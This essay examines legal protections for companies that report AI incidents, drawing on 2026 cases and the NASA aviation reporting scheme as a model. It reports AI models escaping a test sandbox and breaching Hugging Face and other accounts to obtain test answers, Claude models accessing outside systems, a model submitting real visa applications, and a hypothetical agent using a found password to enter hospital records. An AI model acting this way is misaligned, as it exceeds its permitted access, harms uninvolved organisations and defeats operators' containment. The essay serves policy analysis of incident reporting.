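# Safe Harbours and Test Beds for Reporting AI Incidents

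## What is a safe harbour for AI incident reports?

A safe harbour is a rule that shields someone from specified legal consequences if they meet specified conditions. For AI incident reports, it usually shields the company that built or runs an AI system from penalties and lawsuits. The main condition is that the company promptly and honestly tells the right people when the system fails. Developers often learn of a failure before anyone else, and the rule gives them less reason to keep quiet for fear of punishment. The main objection is that people whom the system harmed may need the same information to win compensation, and shielding the company can leave them without it.

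Two sets of disclosures in 2026 brought the question out of the seminar room.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform where developers post AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It had told law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer's data. It did not know whose model was used in the attack.

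Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that the agent had run on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It said that during an internal test of hacking ability, the models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to take the answers to the test. In updates on 28 and 29 July, OpenAI added that it had deactivated the unreleased model and that its models had also entered four accounts on other services during the incident. It also said that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study how AI models behave, would make their own assessment, and it promised a technical report.

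OpenAI may have had no duty to publish any of this. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that the state laws at the time arguably did not cover the event. They also listed what outsiders still could not find out: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives OpenAI had given the models, how long the breach ran before OpenAI noticed, how quickly it then warned those affected, whether it had seen anything similar before, and when it would start testing again and with what safeguards.

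The late July updates filled in some of this. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had issued a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its earlier post and was under heavy pressure to say more.

A negligence claim depends on questions like the ones on that list, such as when the company knew, whether the same thing had happened before, and whether the environment was secure enough. OpenAI said it held back because its review was unfinished, and that may be the whole explanation. But a company in its position has little to gain in court by answering early, and Arnold and Llerena point out that firms that volunteer information also draw more scrutiny than less cooperative firms.

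One company's disclosure can also lead others to disclose. On 30 July Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It describes how a review of old test records found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic cited OpenAI's disclosure of nine days earlier and urged other laboratories to search their own records. Outsiders had no obvious way to find the three cases in Anthropic's files.

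### The visa applications

The second set of disclosures came in October. Anthropic had been testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there.

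The model sent one application in May and 19 in August, and Anthropic reported them on 8 October. These dates come from a State Department official quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department processed none of the applications, and the official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a day later. It sorts the behaviour into four categories, one of which is a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each government agency concerned and briefed the White House, and it judged that the cases had "minimal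 real-world impact".

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded coolly, describing the cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It said that notifying the government was mandatory and that it would not tolerate delay but, as Curi and colleagues noted, it did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to report. "Fraudulent" is an odd word for software that strayed from a practice form to a real one. Prosecutors also use the word, which may discourage the next company with a similar incident in its records from reporting it.

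The episode also shows a difficulty with any rule that rewards prompt reporting, because the length of the delay depends on when counting starts. According to the task force, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The company reported them within a couple of weeks of that discovery, but about five months after the first application.

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. Medicine uses the term "adverse event" for much the same thing. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. A flaw is a weakness in a system that could lead to an incident, whether or not it has.

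By these definitions, the Hugging Face breach was an incident that did harm, because an uninvolved company lost control of data and credentials and had to rebuild part of its systems. The visa applications were closer to a near miss. Whatever let a model in a practice exercise reach the live State Department site was a flaw, and would have been one even if no model had used it.

Official definitions of incidents and near-misses can vary. In October 2026 three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. Hoefer reports that their guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition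 does not require harm to outsiders. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

So the visa applications look like a near miss if the test is harm, but a full incident if the test is control. If a company must report incidents but is only invited to report near misses, the choice of test may determine whether it broke the law by staying silent. If a safe harbour covers only one of the two categories, that choice may also determine whether a company that does report is protected.

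### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes between the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In the Forum's scheme, information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings, threats and lessons among companies, researchers and governments, and it needs no triggering event. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a particular event has happened. The information normally goes one way, from company to authority. Companies usually report because a law or agreement requires it, but they can also do so by choice. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, often in a hurry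 and before anyone understands the cause.

In July, Hugging Face responded to an attack by revoking stolen credentials and rebuilding machines, and reported it by notifying law enforcement. Its public account, written for anyone who might face the same kind of attack, was closer to sharing. The legal position of each activity can differ. For example, a safe harbour that protects a report to a named authority may not protect a blog post containing the same facts.

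The Forum is mostly concerned with sharing. It argues that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear penalties, liability or the loss of a competitive edge. It warns in particular against letting a conversation in a sharing forum trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then sensibly say less. It would also leave most near misses to voluntary reporting, because it argues that broad triggers for mandatory reporting make serious cases harder to pick out.

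The worry about noise is reasonable, but the recommendation is also what one would expect from an association of the companies concerned. Arnold and Llerena, by contrast, think the existing triggers are far too narrow, since most require a report only after injury, death or enormous damage. Often nobody can tell whether an event signals a wider danger until someone investigates it, and that investigation depends on a report. To limit the burden on companies, they propose a simple first notice, with details to follow.

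The disagreement affects how much protection a reporting scheme needs. If companies must by law report only disasters, protection adds little because the facts will usually come out anyway. Protection matters more when companies are required or encouraged to report near misses that no outsider would otherwise discover, because those reports create evidence against them.

### The four forms of protection

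"Safe harbour" covers several quite different promises. There are four main ones, and a scheme can combine them.

Use protection stops anyone from using a report against the company that sent it, but anyone may still prove the same facts from other evidence. Immunity stops anyone from penalising or suing the company over the event itself, whatever the evidence. Under a reduced-penalty scheme, the company is still held responsible but receives a smaller fine, or a warning instead of a fine, because it came forward. Confidentiality restricts who may see the report. One way to provide it is de-identification, which means removing whatever shows who sent the report or whom it concerns.

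A hypothetical case shows how much the first two differ. A clinic uses an AI agent to manage its appointments, and the agent deletes a week's worth. A patient misses a treatment and becomes seriously ill. The developer reports the event to a regulator and admits that its engineers had seen the same fault in testing a month earlier. The patient sues.

With use protection, the patient's lawyer cannot submit the report as evidence, but can still rely on the clinic's own records of the deletion and on testimony from an engineer who remembers the earlier test. If that evidence is enough to prove the case, the developer pays. With immunity, the case fails at the start, whatever the evidence, and the patient bears the loss.

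Suppose instead that the clinic kept no records and the only trace of the earlier test is in the developer's files. Whether the patient has a case now depends on how the use protection is drafted. If the lawyer may learn of the test from the report and then demand the files, the patient still has a case. If the rule also bars evidence that the report led to, the patient probably has none, and use protection has in effect become immunity. This matters more for AI than for many other products because the developer often holds the records. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, observed that people harmed by an AI system can struggle to prove it, or even to recognise that a system was involved.

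Reduced penalties would change only what the regulator does and would not affect the patient's lawsuit. Confidentiality leaves the company's legal liability unchanged, and a regulator can keep a report secret and still punish the company that sent it. But a patient who never learns that the agent was at fault is unlikely to sue, so confidentiality can still protect the company very well. Critics of safe harbours therefore have good reason to examine the confidentiality clause as closely as the immunity clause.

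### Why test beds belong here

A test bed is a shared environment with agreed rules, tools and data in which developers test AI systems before or alongside real use. A regulatory sandbox is a test bed that a regulator runs or approves, and in which it relaxes rules or penalties for those taking part. (Engineers use "sandbox" for something else, an isolated computing environment that is supposed to keep a program away from the outside world. OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox in the engineers' sense. No regulator had a part in it.)

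Test beds matter to incident reporting because their purpose is to find failures. A safe harbour usually applies after an event, when the company is frightened, the injured party is angry and the facts are unclear. The members of a test bed can agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, who is told about it and how soon, and what nobody will be punished for. NTIA described regulatory sandboxes as an approach related to safe harbours, one that lets companies and regulators learn about risks for a limited time without unduly exposing the public to harm or the companies to enforcement.

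The 2026 cases make a safe harbour agreed among the members of a test bed look attractive, since the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three July incidents and the visa applications all began as tests. But neither Hugging Face nor the State Department had agreed to anything, and the members of a test bed cannot waive the rights of an outsider whose systems the model reaches when containment fails. Limiting those rights would require legislation.

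### From a question in 2024 to proposals in 2026

In March 2024, NTIA posed an open question to the US government about what "safeguards, safe harbors, or liability waivers" the law should offer to those who follow trustworthy practices, "including adverse incident disclosure". Few of the people who had sent NTIA comments addressed safe harbours. Some of those who did doubted that companies should have one when their systems had caused harm. Others wanted protection for independent researchers, and perhaps for some auditors, who test AI systems in good faith. NTIA added that a safe harbour might help companies share safety information with one another. It took no position on these options, but urged that any study of them include the views of affected people as well as those who would be protected.

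In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called for clearer protections for those who share information, without choosing among the possible forms. In July Arnold and Llerena asked for firm rules on confidentiality and suggested that companies could pool their reports and remove the names, so that nobody suffers for looking for problems. They did not propose protection from lawsuits. Hoefer cites work by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommended extending reporting schemes to near misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports.

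The hard part of reporting an AI incident is being candid. In their October guidance, the three US agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what an agent did and trace the root cause. Hoefer pointed out in November that a document recording what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it is useful for preventing the next incident, and perhaps just as useful to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor.

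## What legal risks does a developer take by reporting?

A developer that reports an incident gives evidence to people who can penalise or sue it. Usually the incident creates the liability and the report makes it easier to prove. Some risks come from the reporting itself, since a developer can lose the confidentiality of its lawyers' investigation, give away trade secrets or break a promise to a customer. Staying silent is also legally risky, because a developer can be punished under other rules for hiding what it knows.

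Each risk arises in the hypothetical case of the clinic whose patient fell ill after an AI agent deleted its appointments. Suppose also that the agent, while searching for a copy of the deleted appointments, found a hospital's password in an email and logged into the hospital's records. One of the developer's engineers then writes a memo describing these events and the earlier test in which the same fault appeared.

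### The engineer's memo

If the patient sues in a US court, the memo can become evidence even if the developer never reports anything. The patient's lawyers can demand it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They can then show it to a jury, because federal courts generally treat what employees write about their own work as the company's own statement. The line about the earlier test is the most damaging, because ignoring a known danger can lead to punitive damages as well as a finding of negligence.

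A federal evidence rule stops plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of negligence, so that people don't put off repairs for fear of a lawsuit. Many courts do not extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair. A developer that writes down why its agent needed fixing therefore risks having that record used against it in court.

Companies often respond by putting lawyers in charge of the investigation. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers documents a party prepares because of a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the engineer would still have to answer questions about the earlier test.

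A well-known ruling on a data breach shows how easily a company can lose this protection. In 2019 the American bank Capital One disclosed a breach that exposed the data of 106 million applicants, according to the National Law Review. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, for this kind of investigation. After the breach, a new agreement put the work under the bank's outside lawyers, but the tasks were nearly identical to those in the old contract, according to LexBlog. Mandiant's report went first to the lawyers, then to numerous employees, the board, four federal regulators and the bank's auditor. People suing over the breach asked for a copy.

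The bank had to show that Mandiant would not have written the report in substantially the same form without the lawsuits. The judge found that it had not, as Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* explains, and a second judge upheld the order in June 2020. According to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*, however, the first judge refused to order the release of materials related to the report and acknowledged that other courts had protected reports in similar circumstances. The decision rested mainly on the fact that the bank had hired its investigators in advance, and another JD Supra analysis warned that this gives companies conflicting incentives about planning ahead.

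AI developers face the same conflict. A developer that routinely traces root causes, as the October guidance from the three US agencies asks, will struggle to argue that it wrote a particular analysis because of a lawsuit. Sending the analysis to a regulator adds another risk, since most federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, hold that a company that gives a privileged document to the government also loses the privilege against everyone else. The developer can reduce the risk by sending only the facts and withholding the lawyers' analysis, but the regulator then learns less about the cause.

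EU law protects companies less in the European Commission's competition investigations, where the EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers.

### The regulator

A regulator that receives a developer's report may fine the developer, and so may another agency that obtains the report or hears about it. One agency's promise of leniency does not normally bind the others.

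*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could also act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. If the clinic's developer had advertised its agent as thoroughly tested, the memo would help the FTC show that the advertisement was false. If the developer kept the memo secret, the FTC could use that in its case too.

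On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The companies had disclosed in recent months that their agents had hacked outside websites (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). By mid-October the agency had issued subpoenas (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026). It also planned to seek information from METR, which had reviewed the Hugging Face breach (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). A company that brings in an outside reviewer therefore creates a second set of records that an agency can request.

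There is little evidence that this was punishment for candour. The FTC's spokesperson declined to say more, and the agency had reasons to look at these companies that were unrelated to their disclosures. Florida, for example, had sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT in June, before the Hugging Face breach.

A report held by a government is also open to public records requests. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request it from a federal agency. The agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that "confidential" covers at least information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. But the agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and a description of how a patient was harmed may not count as commercial information. State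 agencies follow their own states' public records laws. EU institutions may withhold documents to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours release.

Reporting can also put a developer's trade secrets at risk. The law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, and a useful incident report may describe how the developer trains and instructs its agent and how the safeguards work. The developer ordinarily keeps its trade secret protection if it gives those details to an agency that is bound to confidentiality, but loses it if the details are published.

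### When the agent entered someone else's system

The hospital login raises questions of criminal law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation in order to obtain information, and it lets victims sue for their losses. Congress wrote it with human intruders in mind. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish note in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that no court has yet decided how to judge intent when the intruder is an AI system.

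They nevertheless think a case is plausible. One clause of the Act covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet is reckless. They cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. In June 2026 an executive order told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Act against people who use AI to break into computers.

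One weakness of this argument is that the clause still requires intentional access, and recklessness applies only to the damage that follows. Morris released a program he had designed to spread, whereas nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, according to an analysis on Mondaq. The clinic's developer is even less like Morris, since it built an agent to manage appointments. Under EU law, too, member states need only criminalise intentional intrusion.

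Reporting an incident can expose a developer to a lawsuit because the victim may not otherwise know about it. Cohen and colleagues point out that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not detected the intrusions themselves. The disclosure gave those two the knowledge they would need to sue. Lawyers also draw conclusions from what companies publish. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concluded from "OpenAI's own account" that the conduct would probably have broken the Act if a human had done it.

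### The plaintiff

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August 2026, the same day METR published its independent report. On 29 September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court. Much of its complaint draws on those two reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

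The extra detail changed what a plaintiff could allege. In early August, Cohen and colleagues had described models that escaped their test environment on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's systems two days later, which would have left little time for anyone to notice and intervene. LASST's complaint alleges that agents reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June. It also alleges that OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. On this chronology, OpenAI had seen a serious failure and resumed testing only days before the attack.

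In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

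So far the suit shows that a plaintiff can base a complaint on a developer's candid report, but not that the report can lose the developer the case. LASST is seeking court orders, not damages. It was not the victim of the hack, and it bases its right to sue on the staff time it spent briefing officials and the public about the hack, which the court may find insufficient. Hugging Face, which has the most obvious claim, has not sued. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for what its rogue systems did, so there is little precedent.

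European plaintiffs have traditionally had much less access to a company's files, because most EU countries have nothing like American discovery. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive narrows the gap. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person makes a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. Because the injured person does not have to prove fault, the memo in a European version of the clinic case would matter more as proof that the agent was defective than as proof that the developer knew.

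### The journalist, the investors and the customer

Press coverage brings an incident to the attention of people who can fine the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web covered Anthropic's own risk report under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Many more people will have seen that headline than the article's text, which reported that nobody had accessed customer data or taken the models themselves, and that Anthropic had contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

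Public statements are also easy for plaintiffs to use. In its June complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office claimed "personal knowledge" only of the defendants' public statements and pleaded everything else on "information and belief". It also asked the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Executives may consider this risk of personal liability when deciding whether to approve a disclosure.

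A developer that has sold shares to the public also has duties to investors. Rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The definition covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so the hospital login might fall outside it. The developer takes a larger risk if it tells a regulator that its agents have entered outside systems but tells investors only that they might, because shareholders can then claim that it misled them. The federal appeals court that covers California allowed a claim of that kind to proceed against Google's parent company in 2021. In the EU, listed companies must publish price-sensitive inside information as soon as possible, although they may delay under certain conditions.

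In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its AI agents could lead to large and unpredictable claims, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Insurance may not cover such claims, and the law firm Vorys advises companies to look for gaps in their cyber, professional and directors' policies.

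The last risk comes from the developer's contract with its customer, the clinic. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, treat everything the customer puts into the system as confidential. Anthropic can share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it, which leaves out regulators. Contracts commonly make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, so voluntary reports are riskier than mandatory ones. Near misses are the incidents that companies are most likely to report voluntarily.

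### What would protect against each risk

The table lists each risk and the protection that would address it. "No" in the last column means the regulator receiving the report cannot remove that risk by itself.

| Exposure | Protection that would answer it | Can the receiving regulator grant it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty from that regulator | Reduced penalty, or a promise not to penalise | Yes, within its legal powers |
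| Action by another agency | Use protection that binds every agency | No: the other agencies must agree, or a legislature must act |
| Discovery, and use as proof of knowledge | Use protection in civil courts | No: needs legislation |
| Private lawsuit over the event | Immunity | No: needs legislation |
| Loss of legal privilege | A rule that reporting does not waive privilege | No: needs legislation or a change in court rules |
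| Prosecution for computer intrusion | A commitment from prosecutors | No: only prosecutors or a legislature can give it |
| Lawsuit by the owner of the system entered | Immunity, or the owner's agreement not to sue | No |
| Securities claims | Disclosure rules that fit AI incidents, with protection for companies that follow them | No: the SEC controls its own cases, and limiting shareholders' rights may need legislation |
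| Public records requests | An exemption for incident reports | Partly: it can apply existing exemptions but cannot create new ones |
| Loss of trade secrets | Confidentiality, redaction and de-identification | Partly: it can control its own handling, but a court may still order disclosure |
| Breach of customer contract | A legal right to report, or a contract clause allowing it | No: needs legislation or the customer's consent |

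A regulator acting alone can fully address only the risk in the first row. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* proposes a partial solution, in which developers would send voluntary reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and does not regulate. Legislation would guarantee confidentiality, reporters could withhold their names from everyone but the staff, and employees who reported dangers would be protected from retaliation. Developers would then have much less to fear from the first recipient of a report, but the patient's lawyers could still demand the engineer's memo from the developer.

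### Does fear of liability keep companies quiet?

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, gives the fullest account of these risks. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) blames liability for the fact that companies have not contributed their own incidents after eight years. Someone suing for damages must show a harm, and an incident record is a written account of one. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits awaiting the result. McGregor thinks cases like these make the companies that best understand AI failures the most reluctant to document them.

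Companies still collect some information. McGregor describes "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without using the words "harm" or "incident". The advice to companies is to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to liability.

McGregor has followed the problem longer than almost anyone, but offers testimony rather than measurement. Companies would keep bug reports even if nobody sued them, so the existence of these analogues to incident reports does not prove that fear of lawsuits produced them. Calling something a bug report also gives little protection, since a plaintiff can demand it as easily as an incident report. Robusto observes that existing AI incident databases, which lack legal guarantees of confidentiality, mostly collect cases already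 in the news. Fear of liability would explain this, but so would embarrassment or the absence of any duty to report.

The events of 2026 also count against the strongest version of the claim. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that two of the three victims had not noticed, and OpenAI published a long technical report when lawsuits were clearly likely. Both companies were under intense public scrutiny and had reputations for openness to protect. A small developer that receives little public attention has less to gain from disclosure, and a single lawsuit could ruin it.

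### Does reporting invite lawsuits or help to defeat them?

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that reporting to a proposed national incident database could expose companies to litigation, and that a proposal with that effect was unlikely to be adopted. He also feared that sweeping requirements would burden developers and yield little useful information, and preferred a narrower focus on critical incidents.

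Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, the AI governance non-profit behind the proposal, said that a well-designed system reduces the risk of litigation. Jeanmarie argued that companies in court have to show they acted reasonably, and that one that took part in monitoring, learned from reported incidents and made improvements "has documented evidence of due diligence". Cohen and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, similarly advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved a test with reduced safeguards, because this record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness.

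Jeanmarie's argument holds for a company that acts on what it learns. If the clinic's developer had reported the fault when it first appeared in testing, fixed it and checked the fix, its file would have been its best evidence. The actual developer saw the fault and left it alone, so its file would help the patient's case. A shared database adds a risk for careless companies, since a plaintiff could argue that a developer should have known about a fault because a competitor had already reported it. Even for a careful company, proof of reasonable care may not defeat a product liability claim that does not depend on negligence.

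Thierer is right that reports can be used in lawsuits, as LASST's complaint shows. But limiting the duty to critical incidents would not avoid this problem, because those are the incidents most likely to end in court, with or without a report. A near miss usually leaves nobody with an injury to sue over, but its report can create a legal risk for the developer later, if the same fault hurts someone. Keeping that report out of court would make the developer more willing to file it, but could deprive the injured person of the clearest proof that the developer knew about the fault.

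## How does aviation protect those who report?

American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees anything. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reports it promptly can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence. Airlines run similar schemes for their employees, and a separate law keeps accident investigators' conclusions out of civil trials. Most of these arrangements protect an individual from a regulator. Advocates of AI incident reporting often cite them as a model, but a safe harbour for AI incidents would usually protect a company, sometimes from the people its system harmed.

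### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same spot six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

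The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following spring and soon asked NASA to run it. The FAA expected to learn more if a third party received the reports and kept the reporters anonymous, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular that sets out the current rules. NASA does aviation research but cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences.

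The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, with FAA funding. Its analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

### What happens to a report

A pilot fills in a form online or on paper, giving their name and contact details in a section at the top called the identification strip. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one of them may phone the pilot to clarify a detail. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report and destroys the original, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains. The pilot then holds the only proof of having filed. The FAA stated in its 2021 circular that confidentiality had never failed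 under NASA's management.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. It has received more than 2.3 million in total. These numbers partly reflect how willing people are to report, so they are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. Fewer than a fifth of the reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

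When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever is responsible. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a painted X marking pavement at Los Angeles International Airport that aircraft were not supposed to use. The airport replied that the area met the official standards, but accepted that the X might be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA cannot order such a change, and an inspector checking for violations would have found none.

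### What the pilot gets in return

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report to NASA in an enforcement action. This is a strong form of use protection because it also covers any information derived from the report. The FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources, such as radar records.

If it does, the pilot can ask for a second protection, a waiver of the penalty. The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

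- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA's briefing calls this "The Immunity Concept". In safe-harbour terms it is a reduced penalty, because the finding of a violation still stands.

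A pilot who fails one of the conditions does not necessarily lose everything. The table shows what remains.

| What the pilot reports | Does NASA remove the name? | Can the FAA use the report against the pilot? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation, in time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inadvertent violation, too late | Yes | No | No |
| Inadvertent violation within five years of an earlier finding | Yes | No | No |
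| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | Yes | No | No |
| Accident or crime | No | Yes | No |

People who report an accident or a crime to NASA may not realize that they lose their anonymity. NASA forwards reports of accidents to accident investigators and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name still on them. It tells people not to send such reports.

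Most reports describe much smaller events. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, recalls clipping the corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and Accascina misheard it as permission to enter. The mistake had no consequences, but it could have been dangerous in busier airspace. Accascina reported it because NASA could not punish anyone and was not interested in assigning blame.

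### Day 3 and day 12

Straying from an assigned altitude, another common mistake, accounted for 16% of reports to one programme for charter operators in the first half of 2025 (Lynch, 2025, *ACSF*). In a hypothetical case, a pilot with a clean record mis-sets the autopilot and levels off 600 feet too high. The controller notices and tells the pilot at once, and the FAA opens a case using the radar record.

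If the pilot reports to NASA on day 3, the FAA can record a violation but cannot fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The pilot proves the date of filing with the stamped strip.

If the pilot waits until day 12, the report is two days late, because the ten-day limit began with the controller's call on day 0. The FAA still cannot use the report, but it can now impose a penalty based on the radar record. It would weigh its usual factors, such as how much danger the pilot caused and whether the pilot acted deliberately. Other pilots can still learn from the late report.

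If the controller said nothing and the pilot first heard of the mistake on day 5, a report on day 12 would still be in time, unless the pilot should have noticed the mistake earlier. In its summary of the rules, NASA mentions only ten days from the event, so a cautious pilot would not rely on the later deadline.

If the FAA records a violation against the pilot who filed on day 3, that pilot cannot get another waiver for a mistake made in the next five years, however promptly they report it.

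### Reporting through the airline

Airline employees can also report to their employer through the Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and the employees' union reviews each report. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, if the committee agrees to accept a report, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, and the committee works out how to prevent a repeat. If the committee rejects the report, the employee may face enforcement.

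The employee gives up anonymity and gets a more flexible judgement. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) lets the committee decide how much a report's lateness matters, so the pilot who files on day 12 could do better here than with NASA. A 2018 law, reproduced in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, also requires the committee to start by presuming that a report is valid. The union's seat on the committee matters because the employee is admitting a mistake to the employer and the FAA, the two bodies most able to end their career.

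Airlines also collect data that no employee has to volunteer. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), recorders on an airline's aircraft log how crews fly, and analysts look for patterns such as approaches that are too fast. AVweb's *FOQA* describes how fears of FAA enforcement, public records requests and discovery in civil lawsuits held these programmes back.

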